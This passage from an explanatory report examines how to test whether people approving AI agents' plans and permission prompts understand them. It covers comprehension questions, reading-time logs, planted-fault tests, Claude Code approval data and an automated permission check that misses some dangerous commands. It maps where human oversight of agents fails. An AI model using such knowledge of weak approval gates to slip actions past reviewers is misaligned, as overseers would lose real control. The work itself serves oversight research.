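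Adding "I don't know" as an option reduces guessing if the marking is sensible. The QuIC gives 50 points out of 100 for "unsure", so a patient who ticked it throughout would score 50. Kashur, Ezekowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)*, used the same rule with 18 Canadian heart-attack patients and counted any score from 41 to 70 as "partial understanding", which would include a patient who was unsure about every question. They acknowledge that their cut-offs were arbitrary, since medicine has no agreed definition of adequate understanding. With approvers, it is better to give no marks for "I don't know" but to count those answers separately from wrong ones, because someone who knows they are missing a fact can ask for it.

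The main alternative is **teach-back**, a technique that doctors and nurses use to check their own explanations. The doctor asks the patient to repeat the explanation in their own words, corrects any mistake and asks again. Teach-back is meant to teach, so an assessor who wants to measure understanding has to record the first attempt, before any correction. The assessor might ask an approver to explain the clean-up as if to the head of sales. If the approver said "We're getting rid of dead accounts", that would reveal the misunderstanding without any hint from the assessor.

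Teach-back takes longer to mark, and two people should mark the answers separately and check their agreement, as two experts would when drafting the key. Markers can also mistake a fluent paraphrase for understanding. For example, "It finds accounts unused for two years, exports them, then deletes them and emails the owners" paraphrases the plan well but leaves out all the facts that matter. The assessor should therefore ask what will be different afterwards, and for whom.

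### When to ask, and whether to hide the plan

The studies that Tam and colleagues pooled tested people at times ranging from before they signed the consent form to more than five years after the trial. Studies that tested later found lower scores for understanding confidentiality and for naming a risk. A low score after a long delay may only mean that people forgot, so an assessor should ask within minutes of approval. Asking before the agent starts also leaves time to stop the plan if the answer is wrong. Some companies may want to require a correct answer for approval, but the question would then change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

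Even a question asked after approval can affect how people read a plan if they expect it. Emanuel and colleagues told participants that the study would evaluate their comprehension and put a timer on each page to encourage reading, and three-quarters of participants said they had read the form carefully. People approving their thirtieth plan of the week probably don't read that carefully. To learn how well they usually understand plans, the assessor should question them about a small random sample without announcing in advance which plans it includes.

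Most consent studies make people answer from memory, including one by Emanuel and colleagues, who note that such questionnaires may measure recall more than comprehension. An approver at work can normally scroll back to the plan, so hiding it makes the test harder than the job. But if the plan stays on screen, some questions don't test understanding, because people can copy the answer to a question like "What happens in step 2?" Finding the right passage can also be difficult. In one study in the review by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, participants had the consent text in front of them, and correct answers about the trial's benefits still ranged from about 35 to 97 per cent, depending on whether they found the passage.

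For most purposes, it is best to keep the plan visible and ask questions that its text doesn't answer. The assessor should close the agent's chat window, though, because an approver who asks the agent will get answers from the same source as the faulty plan.

Hiding the plan is useful when the assessor wants to know what the approver had in mind when they clicked approve. Aviation researchers have a method for this, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s to compare cockpit designs. A pilot flies a simulator, which stops without warning at a random moment. The screens go blank, and the pilot answers a few quick questions before the flight resumes. The questions cover what is there, such as the position of another aircraft, what it means, and what will happen next. The researcher then checks the answers against the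 simulator's data for that moment.

Those three kinds of question resemble the three levels of understanding a plan. However, Endsley's third level is prediction, and an approver must also judge whether the predicted result is acceptable. Her method suits approvers who stay to watch an agent work. In a copy of the company's system, the assessor could freeze the clean-up between steps and ask which accounts the agent has already changed, whether anyone can still restore them and what it will do next. The assessor can check the first answer against the agent's log and the state of the copy, which also help with checking the others. Freezes are timed at random because people who can predict a freeze will prepare for it. Even so, approvers learn from the first few freezes what the assessor considers important, and they may start watching for it. Freezing the agent on the live system would be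 unwise, because a pause halfway through a deletion could leave the data in a worse state than finishing the deletion or never starting it.

### What raises scores, and the problem of teaching to the test

Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed randomised trials of 54 attempts to improve consent. To combine results from tests of different lengths, they divided each gain by the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely the scores spread, so a gain of 1 means the average score rose by one standard deviation.

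| Change to the consent process | Pooled gain, in standard deviations | Attempts with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler or better designed forms | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) | 9 of 22 |
| Longer discussion | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) | 3 of 6 |
| Video or computer presentation | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) | 5 of 16 |
| Test with feedback | Not pooled | 1 of 3 |

The gain from better forms is very large, but it comes mostly from simulations. Among people deciding whether to join a real study, the gain was only 0.57, with an interval that just includes zero. One rewritten form raised emergency-room patients' scores from 72 to 88 per cent in a simulated trial, while another raised real cancer-trial patients' scores only from 69 to 72 per cent.

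The evidence for longer discussion is a little more convincing, but still thin. Nishimura and colleagues report the gain as 0.53 in their summary and 1.03 in their results, and it is significant either way. In one of the real trials, cancer patients who also had a telephone conversation with a nurse scored 83 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those who did not. The equivalent for an agent's plan would be a five-minute conversation with somebody who knows the database.

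Shortening the text is not enough by itself. The three-page summary that Emanuel and colleagues tested did no better than the 21-page original. The version that worked was more than four times as long as the summary and used plain sentences, tables of risks and a timeline of visits.

Testing people and telling them what they got wrong seems the most direct remedy, but it is the hardest to evaluate. The one success came from a study that had elderly volunteers repeat the same quiz, up to three times, if they made a mistake. Scores rose from 69 to 89 per cent, but people may have either come to understand the trial or learned the answers to that quiz. Someone who knows nothing but rules out one wrong option at each attempt has a 75 per cent chance of getting a four-option question right within three tries. Nishimura and colleagues add that many studies of this kind retest only the people who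 failed at first, which means the studies are no longer proper randomised comparisons.

The same objection applies to any organisation that trains approvers and then reports their scores. If the training covers backup limits because the test does, approvers will learn to mention backups but may still miss other kinds of danger. Rewording the questions does little to prevent this. The assessor needs new questions about an unfamiliar plan, preferably one that goes wrong for a different reason, and the trainers shouldn't see those questions beforehand. If scores improve on the new plan too, that is good evidence of understanding; otherwise, the approvers have mostly learned the test.

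### Questions for the account clean-up

Three questions would cover most of what matters in the running example. The approver can look at the plan throughout, but can't return to an earlier question.

1. **"Who will notice when step 3 has run, and what will they notice first?"** The approver answers in writing. A full answer mentions paying customers whose programs stop working before they have had any email.
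2. **"Ten days after the deletion, you find that 30 accounts are missing from the export file. Where can you get their data?"** The right answer is "nowhere", because the backups last only seven days.
3. **"A program connects to an account every night, but nobody has logged in to the account for three years. What will the agent do with it?"** The options are to keep it, to ask the owner first, to suspend it for a month, or to export and delete it. The last is correct.

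The order matters because the third question reveals the answer to the first. After reading about a program that connects every night, many approvers will realise what is wrong with the plan. They should be free to withdraw their approval then, but the assessor should score their original answer to the first question.

The approver can't answer any of the three questions by copying from the plan. If the plan leaves out facts that would change the decision, a low score is the correct result, though it may be the plan's fault rather than the approver's. "I'd have to check with billing" is a sensible reply to the first question, but it is also a reason not to have approved the plan yet.

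"Does the plan delete accounts with no login for 24 months, yes or no?" would be a bad question. Anyone can find the answer in steps 1 and 3, and half of those who don't look will guess it. Worse, a manager who wrongly believes that only abandoned accounts will be deleted will also answer correctly. A company could ask every approver this question, report a score of 98 per cent and still lose the forty customers.

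Before using any of these questions, the assessor should try them on people who know the system well. The QuIC's developers gave their own test to the staff who had been obtaining consent. The staff averaged about 92, far above the patients, but only 28 of 61 agreed with the official answer that the main reason for clinical trials is to help future patients. Either the staff shared the patients' misconception or the question was debatable. If the database engineer and the head of sales disagree about the answer to a question on the clean-up, the assessor has to settle the correct answer before marking anyone else's.

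## Reading the record of clicks and seconds

Comprehension questions take up approvers' time, and approvers who expect them may read more carefully than usual. Data that the software collects in the background avoids both problems. Depending on the product, an organisation may know how long a plan stayed open and whether the approver scrolled to the end, opened the details, edited or rejected the plan, or told the software to stop asking for approval. These records can sometimes show that a person did not read a plan, but they are much weaker evidence that someone understood one.

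### How much someone can read in six seconds

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, cite a review of 190 studies that puts adults' average reading speed for non-fiction between 175 and 300 words a minute. The middle of that range is about 240. If an approver reads at *r* words a minute and has a plan of *w* words open for *t* seconds, the share of it they can read is at most

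*rt* / (60*w*).

A 400-word plan takes 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Someone who approves it after six seconds has had time to read about 24 words, or 6 per cent of the plan. At 300 words a minute, they would get through 30 words. Reading the whole plan in six seconds would require reading 4,000 words a minute.

This assumes that the clock starts when the approver can first see the plan. Many agents write the plan while the user watches. If the log starts timing only when the approve button appears, a person who read along will seem to have skipped the plan. An approver may also have discussed the plan in a meeting, or read an earlier version and needed to read only the changes. An assessor should check for these explanations before concluding that somebody didn't read the plan.

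A long approval time is much weaker evidence, because the approver may have taken a phone call. Even someone who spent a minute studying the five steps of the account clean-up, which take six and a half seconds to read, would not learn about the forty paying customers.

An organisation with many approvals on record can compare the time people spend on plans of different lengths. At 240 words a minute, people who read plans in full should take about 75 seconds longer over 400 words than over 100. If the median times are the same, most approvers are probably not reading the longer plans in full. The median is a better guide than the average because one approver who leaves a plan open over lunch can raise the average a great deal.

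### Licences and a clause about kidneys

Some of the best evidence on agreeing without reading comes from software licences. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) used records of every web page that a panel of American households visited in January 2007. They counted how often visitors to 66 companies that sold or gave away software online opened the licence agreement. Among 120,545 visits to retailers, 55 included at least one second on a licence. The licences averaged 2,277 words, and half of the people who opened one spent 29 seconds or less on it, enough time to read about 116 words. Bakos and colleagues published a larger version in 2014, covering 48,154 visitors and 90 companies, and again found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence.

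The researchers left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at the checkout, so their figures describe how often people go looking for terms, whereas an agent puts its plan in front of the approver. But Marotta-Wurgler found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who did read it were equally likely to buy whether or not the terms were one-sided. So a log entry showing that an approver opened the details is weak evidence that the details affected the decision.

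Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch tested what people do when the text contains something no reader should accept. They invented a social network called NameDrop and asked people to sign up, supposedly to evaluate the site before its launch. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar, 2016) summarises the first study, in which the terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child and allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Of 543 participants, all undergraduates, 74 per cent used a shortcut to skip the privacy policy. Everyone had to open the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. Half spent 14 seconds or less on them, and 98 per cent missed the planted clauses.

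The second study involved 500 Americans aged 50 or over, and the terms now required users to give up a kidney within six months and pay for its removal. Participants spent a median of 32 seconds on the 4,741-word text. About 93 per cent spent less than five minutes, which is too short for even a fast reader to cover a third of it. The terms were accepted by 417 people. When the researchers asked about concerns, four people mentioned the kidney clause.

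The figures for missed clauses are less reliable than the timings. Some participants may have noticed the clause and taken it for a joke, or not bothered to write about it. They were also members of a paid survey panel, and the survey continued whether they agreed or not, so neither answer had consequences for them. But the times don't depend on what people chose to mention, and most participants' times were too short for a full reading.

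Eighty-three people refused the terms, far more than the four who mentioned the clause, and on average they spent about as long on the text as the people who accepted. A company that took those refusals as evidence of careful reading would probably have been wrong about most of them. Asking people how long they had read would not have helped either. In another part of the same survey, participants claimed to have spent over 16 minutes on average reading Facebook's privacy policy when they joined.

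### Why contract law can tolerate unread terms

American law generally holds people to standard contracts that they didn't read. Bakos and colleagues explain that buyers have a duty to read, and the law treats them as having given "blanket assent" to reasonable terms even if they don't. But a court can strike down a term as unconscionable if it is one-sided enough to "shock the conscience" and the buyer had no meaningful chance to consider it. Some courts also refuse to enforce terms that are hard to read or understand, and give buyers the rights that a reasonable consumer would expect.

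This arrangement is workable for contracts because a court can usually step in before an unread term causes serious harm. NameDrop's kidney clause has no effect until someone tries to enforce it, and then a judge can refuse. An agent, however, may carry out step 3 of the account clean-up seconds after the click. A court could later decide who should pay for the damage, but it could not restore the accounts once the backups had expired. The approver therefore has to decide whether the plan is reasonable before approving it, rather than rely on a judge to decide afterwards.

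Standard contracts also have many potential readers, and some economists argue that a careful minority can protect everyone else, because sellers who offer bad terms would lose the careful buyers' business. The judge in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) reasoned similarly when he enforced a licence packed inside a software box, writing that competition among vendors protects consumers. Bakos and colleagues tested the argument using rough estimates of what maintenance and support cost a seller. They found that about 20 per cent of shoppers would have to read the licence for good terms to pay for themselves, some 200 times the share who opened one. The argument is even weaker for agent plans, because an agent writes the clean-up plan once, for one company, and the approver may be the only person who ever sees it.

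### What people do with browser warnings

However, people do not click through everything. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings, using data that Chrome and Firefox sent back to their makers. The warnings filled the page, and users could turn back or continue to the site. The table shows how often they continued.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
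|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning are nearly always correct, so most users made the right choice. Identity warnings can indicate an attack, but they also appear when a website's owner has set up a server badly, in which case clicking through may be sensible. The browser usually can't tell which has happened. Chrome's 70.2 per cent therefore mixes justified and careless decisions in unknown proportions, as does an approval rate for an agent's plans.

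Part of the gap between the browsers may come from how often each one repeated a warning. By default, Firefox remembered a user's exception and did not warn them about that site again, whereas Chrome warned them on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. That person ignores one of two warnings in Firefox, or 50 per cent, and nine of ten in Chrome, or 90 per cent. A "don't ask again" option in an agent has the same effect, so two approval rates are comparable only if the products and their users save exceptions in the same way.

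Of the Chrome users who clicked through an identity warning, 47 per cent did so within 1.5 seconds, which is enough time to read six words at 240 words a minute. The same share of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds, enough for fourteen words. Many users who made the safe choice had therefore also barely read the warning, and may have reacted to its appearance. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6 per cent of the warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details.

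Still, some people seem to have been thinking. To continue past an identity warning, Firefox users had to go through a second window with a box, ticked by default, that made the exception permanent. They unticked it 21.3 per cent of the time, which suggests they remained wary of the site. Chrome's warning named the specific problem, and users continued past 81.8 per cent of warnings about an unrecognised issuer but only 57.4 per cent of those about an expired certificate. Firefox named the problem only in the second window, after users had started to bypass the warning, and the type of problem made little difference to whether they continued.

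An organisation can look for the same kind of variation in its own logs. If approvers take two seconds over a command that renames a file and two seconds over one of similar length that deletes a table of customers, the content is probably not affecting how they decide. Taking longer over the deletion would be weaker evidence that they understood it, because a frightening word such as "delete" can slow people down without telling them what the command will destroy.

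Akhawe and Felt also give a reason to prefer records of ordinary use to laboratory studies. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 80 per cent of participants clicked through Firefox's identity warning, compared with 33 per cent in ordinary use. Many participants said in an exit survey that they had felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The warning changed slightly between the studies, so the laboratory may not explain the whole difference.

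### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of attention to a prompt that a person has seen many times. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through warnings about the most common type of identity error more often and faster than the others, which is consistent with habituation. But users may also have learned from experience that this error is usually harmless. A fast approval therefore doesn't show whether the approver has stopped paying attention or has learned that such requests are usually safe.

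Experiments can control what people see and how often. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues combined brain scans and eye tracking with a field experiment on permission warnings. Over three weeks, participants became substantially less likely to heed the warnings. *From Warning to Wallpaper* describes a brain-scanning experiment with 25 people and another that tracked 80 people's cursor movements on their own computers as a proxy for attention. Software makers could collect cursor data without a scanner.

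The effect can also spread from one kind of message to another. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. An approver who has dismissed chat alerts and calendar reminders all morning may already be less attentive when the agent makes its first request. An organisation that counts only the agent's prompts will underestimate how many interruptions its approvers have had.

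The fall in adherence in the field experiment is more direct evidence than a weaker brain response to a repeated image, since a person with that weaker response might still notice a dangerous change in the image. An Anthropic study also provides more direct evidence, because its paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

To look for habituation in a log, an assessor can sort decisions by how many prompts the approver had already seen that day. If the median decision time falls from eight seconds to two while the prompts stay equally long and varied, approvers are reading less of each one. The assessor can also compare the total time prompts were open with the time needed to read them. Reading 200 prompts of 50 words each takes about 42 minutes, so if they were open for ten minutes in all, the approver read at most about a quarter of the text.

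### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex and look at plans more closely. It was arguing for replacing prompts with auto mode, and it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

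Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93 per cent. If the company calculated both figures in the same way, the share of prompts that users reject has fallen from 7 to 3 per cent. Habituation, a better agent or a change in who still sees prompts could explain the fall.

Many users have changed their settings to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules that amount to nearly the same thing, such as allowing anything that starts with "python". A Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs, so that rule permits much more than it appears to. Users who write it may not realise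 this, and the settings file doesn't record whether they do.

Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, so the 97 per cent figure covers only the prompts that still appear.

Careful users may also turn prompts off. A programmer may be working on a disposable copy of a system, where mistakes do no harm. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. It notes that the default settings required approval of each action, so some of these users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more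 often. They may be supervising the agent during the work instead of before it, which a count of approvals would not show.

The contrast between prompts and plans has several possible explanations besides attention. One is that users have good reason to reject plans more often. Suppose that people are equally careful with both, rejecting 90 per cent of the requests they ought to reject and 1 per cent of the others. If 2 per cent of prompts and 43 per cent of plans deserve rejection, they will reject

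- 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 3 per cent of prompts, and
- 0.43 × 0.90 + 0.57 × 0.01 ≈ 39 per cent of plans.

These inputs are invented, but they reproduce Anthropic's figures without assuming any difference in care. The figures would also fit users who reject 3 per cent of prompts at random but read every plan closely. We can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is closer to the truth.

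Plans quite plausibly deserve rejection more often, because a plan that isn't dangerous might still use the wrong library, do too much or misunderstand a vague request. Users also reject plans to revise them. Telling the agent to keep planning takes little effort and may only mean that the user has thought of something to add. If users reject 39 per cent of all versions, regardless of how many came before, and keep revising until they are satisfied, every task still ends in approval, after an average of 1 / 0.61 ≈ 1.6 versions.

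The people may also differ, since someone who chooses plan mode probably wants to review plans, whereas Manual mode shows prompts to everyone who uses it. Plans also appear less often than prompts, so users have less chance to become habituated to them. That would support Anthropic's interpretation, but an assessor would have to look at what users rejected and why to distinguish it from the others.

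The comments users write when they reject a plan are a good place to start. "Use the company's colours" shows a preference, while "Step 3 would cut off customers who connect through the API" shows that the user predicted a consequence. An assessor could sort a random sample of rejections into these two groups, with a third for rejections that give no reason. Including only people who received both plans and prompts would allow the assessor to compare each user with themselves. This would reveal faults that users caught, but not how many they missed.

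### What each kind of record can support

| Record | What it can support | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Very short time on a long plan | The approver didn't read it all on this occasion | They had read it earlier, or the clock started late |
| Long time | There was enough time to read | The approver was away or doing something else |
| No scrolling | Text below the edge of the window stayed out of view | They read the plan in another window |
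| Details opened | The approver could have seen the extra facts | An accidental click or passing curiosity |
| Edit | They noticed the part they changed | A matter of taste, unrelated to the plan's effects |
| Rejection | They didn't want to go ahead on those terms | A misreading, a new idea or an automatic refusal |
| "Don't ask again" | They made no separate decision about later actions | Familiarity with the command, or annoyance at the prompts |

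Edits are usually the most informative. If the manager changes step 3 of the account clean-up from "delete" to "suspend for a month", she has at least considered whether the company can undo a deletion. If she adds "except accounts with a connection in the last 90 days", she has almost certainly noticed that some accounts without logins are still in use. Each edit is evidence about only one item on the answer key, so she may still not know that the backups last just seven days.

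Before counting rejections, an assessor has to remove any that no person made. According to Anthropic's documentation, when recent versions of Claude Code run without the interactive terminal, they start in Manual mode by default and automatically deny calls that need approval, unless a rule or script has allowed them. A company that runs the agent this way overnight could log hundreds of automatic rejections.

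### Why a minimum reading time would not work

If a manager responded to six-second approvals by requiring at least 100 seconds for a 400-word plan, approvers could open the plan and answer their email until the time was up. The average time would rise, and the log would lose the very short times that had identified unread plans. A cluster of approvals at 101 or 102 seconds would suggest that people were waiting for the limit to pass. If the company also required scrolling or mouse movement, people could do both without reading.

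A target would also slow down people who have good reasons to be quick. An engineer approving the third version of a plan, with one line changed, would have to wait as long as someone seeing it for the first time. And the team that configures the agent could meet a length-based target by shortening the plans. Cutting a plan from 400 words to 100 reduces the required time from 100 seconds to 25, but the missing text might include the only mention of the backups.

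Timing is more useful if the organisation doesn't reward or punish approvers for it. An assessor can use the reading-time bound to identify approvals that were too fast for reading, and ask comprehension questions after some of them. The assessor should ask the same questions after a random sample of slower approvals, to find out how many people took their time and still misunderstood.

The organisation can also report the maximum number of approvals that could have followed a full reading. If 70 of 100 approvals of long plans were too fast for a full reading, and the assessor has ruled out earlier reading and clocks that started late, at most 30 of the 100 followed one. Approvers may have understood more than 30 of the plans, if some who approved quickly already knew the system well, or they may have understood none.

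## Planting known faults and counting how many are caught

An assessor can directly test whether people would stop a bad plan by putting a known error or harmful step into a plan or prompt and seeing whether the approver rejects it. Logs show how quickly people approve plans, but they don't show this. Because the assessor knows which requests are faulty, the test gives both a catch rate and a false alarm rate, which an approval log doesn't separate.

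### Setting up the test

The answer key is a good source of realistic faults, such as a plan that affects the wrong objects, uses more access than the task needs, or deletes something that has no backup. For the account clean-up, the assessor could write two versions of the plan, identical except that the faulty one omits the exception for accounts with a connection in the last 90 days. Each approver sees only one version. If approvers reject the faulty version clearly more often, the missing exception is almost certainly the reason.

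A planted fault is fair if the approver could find it with the information they have at work. Before it is used, two qualified colleagues who know that something is wrong should try to find it. If they can't, an approver who misses it has not been careless.

The assessor then mixes faulty requests with sound ones in random order. Without sound requests, an approver who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The assessor needs to test the sound requests too, with a dry run or in a copy of the system. Otherwise, some rejections counted as false alarms will be correct rejections of faults the assessor overlooked.

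The test must not let anything harmful run, whatever the approver clicks. With a permission prompt, the assessor can change the displayed text and disconnect the approve button from the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) instead had 22 people oversee recordings of OpenAI's web agent, Operator, using websites designed to manipulate their users. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulative design. Recordings also ensure that everyone judges the same actions, which is hard to arrange with a live agent.

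For each request, the assessor records the decision, the number of requests the approver had already seen, and the reason for any rejection. The assessor has to ask for a reason after every rejection, because asking only after planted faults would reveal which faults were planted.

At the end, the assessor asks whether anything seemed odd before explaining the test. *SusBench* (2025), which added manipulative pop-ups and offers to websites, interviewed participants in this order. Four participants (13.8 per cent) had suspected that the study had added them. If most had suspected this, their behaviour would have revealed little about how they normally use the web.

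### Sensitivity and readiness to reject

Suppose one approver rejects 50 per cent of faulty plans and 5 per cent of sound ones, while another rejects 80 per cent of faulty plans and 21 per cent of sound ones. The second approver catches more faults, but she may be better at telling faulty plans from sound ones or may just reject plans more readily. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

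The theory assumes that each request gives the approver an impression of how dangerous it is. Faulty requests seem more dangerous on average, but the impressions overlap, and the approver rejects anything above a personal threshold. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between their averages is

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area below it. This distance, called sensitivity, is zero for someone who rejects faulty and sound requests equally often. The threshold is

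−½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)],

and a higher value means that the approver is less ready to reject.

Both approvers in the example have a *d*′ of about 1.65, so they are equally good at telling faulty plans from sound ones. But the first has a threshold of 0.8, while the second's is roughly zero. Training the first approver to recognise faults might waste time if her problem is that she dislikes holding up a colleague's work.

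In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw an ordinary prompt rejected 54 of 120 unsafe requests and 10 of 120 sound ones, giving a *d*′ of about 1.3 and a threshold of about 0.75. The formula fails if someone catches every fault or raises no false alarms, because *z* is then infinite. The usual fix is to adjust the count by half an item, so that 10 catches out of 10 become 9.5, or 95 per cent.

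### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

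The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the check blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them stopped, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

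Testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. The commands that got past the check therefore seem to have been harder for testers to catch too. If the testers had reviewed the commands that the check allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

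With this many testers, chance would rarely move the overall catch rate outside about 12 to 16 per cent. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a permission prompt can fail to stop most people from approving an obviously dangerous command. It is much weaker evidence about what those people understood, because nobody asked them. A tester may have recognised that a command was destructive but approved it anyway, assuming that nothing of value could be lost in a study environment.

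Professionals working on their own company's systems have more reason to be careful. Firefox users, for example, heeded identity warnings more often in ordinary use than in the laboratory. But Anthropic's testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Higher stakes would probably help but might not solve the problem. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare items, but that an item's frequency still had a stronger effect than its reward.

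Each tester saw only one planted fault, so the result could mean either that about one tester in seven was careful throughout or that every tester was careful about one time in seven. A company could deal with the first problem by choosing better approvers, but not the second.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent also has more than one possible explanation. Testers may have become tired or habituated. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, and people whose sessions ran past 50 prompts may already have differed from the others, for example by approving things faster.

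### Estimating the testers' sensitivity

Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their *d*′. To get a rough idea, we can borrow the 3 per cent of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary work:

*d*′ = *z*(0.136) − *z*(0.03) ≈ −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8.

That would be poor. The threshold would be about 1.5, so the testers would also have been very reluctant to reject anything.

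The assumption is weak, though, because the 3 per cent comes from other people working on their own projects. Some of their rejections were presumably correct, and others may only have reflected a change of mind. The testers' *d*′ would be 1.2 if their false alarm rate was 1 per cent, but only 0.2 if it was 10 per cent.

The same gap makes the decline during the sessions hard to interpret. If the false alarm rate stayed at 3 per cent, *d*′ fell from 0.9 to 0.2, so people almost stopped distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. But if the false alarm rate fell from 4 to 0.7 per cent, *d*′ stayed at 0.8, and people only became less willing to reject commands.

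A single *d*′ may not describe any of the testers, either. Suppose 11 per cent of them read every prompt and caught any fault, while the rest rejected 3 per cent of prompts without reading them. The overall catch rate would again be 13.6 per cent. The assessor would have to show each person several faulty prompts, along with sound ones, to distinguish this group from one in which everybody is slightly attentive.

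### Who ran the test, and on which commands

The results appeared in Anthropic's announcement that auto mode would become the default, so the company had an interest in people scoring low and its check scoring high. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used or how it chose them. The check may also do best when a command is clearly dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous cases and found that it missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported, particularly because it did not monitor file edits. Anthropic's earlier figures for real traffic, as quoted in that evaluation, were that auto mode missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4 per cent of safe ones. There is no figure for how often the testers blocked safe commands.

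Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. On his blog the day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that people tire of constant confirmations and that auto mode is the better solution, but pointed out that the check would have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the announcement's claim that auto mode had withstood every attempt to hijack the agent with hidden instructions.

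### Why people miss rare faults

Like tiredness and low stakes, rarity can also lower the catch rate. People miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the experiment that started this research, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target that was present in 50 per cent or 1 per cent of displays. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of targets missed rose from 7 per cent to 30 per cent when targets were rare.

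Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into routine screening at a hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 per cent to only about 1 per cent. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in routine work and 12 per cent in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, so those seven were visible.

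The false alarm rate was 20 per cent in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory. These rates give a threshold of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, and a *d*′ of 1.4 and 1.8 respectively. With so few cases, the difference in *d*′ could be due to chance. The settings also differed in other ways besides the number of cancers, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real.

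Pooled evidence also suggests that rarity mainly affects the threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher (95 per cent interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their sensitivity did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

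A higher threshold is partly sensible. Let *p* be the share of requests that are faulty, and suppose that only mistakes have a cost. The cheapest policy is to reject a request when the evidence is at least

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

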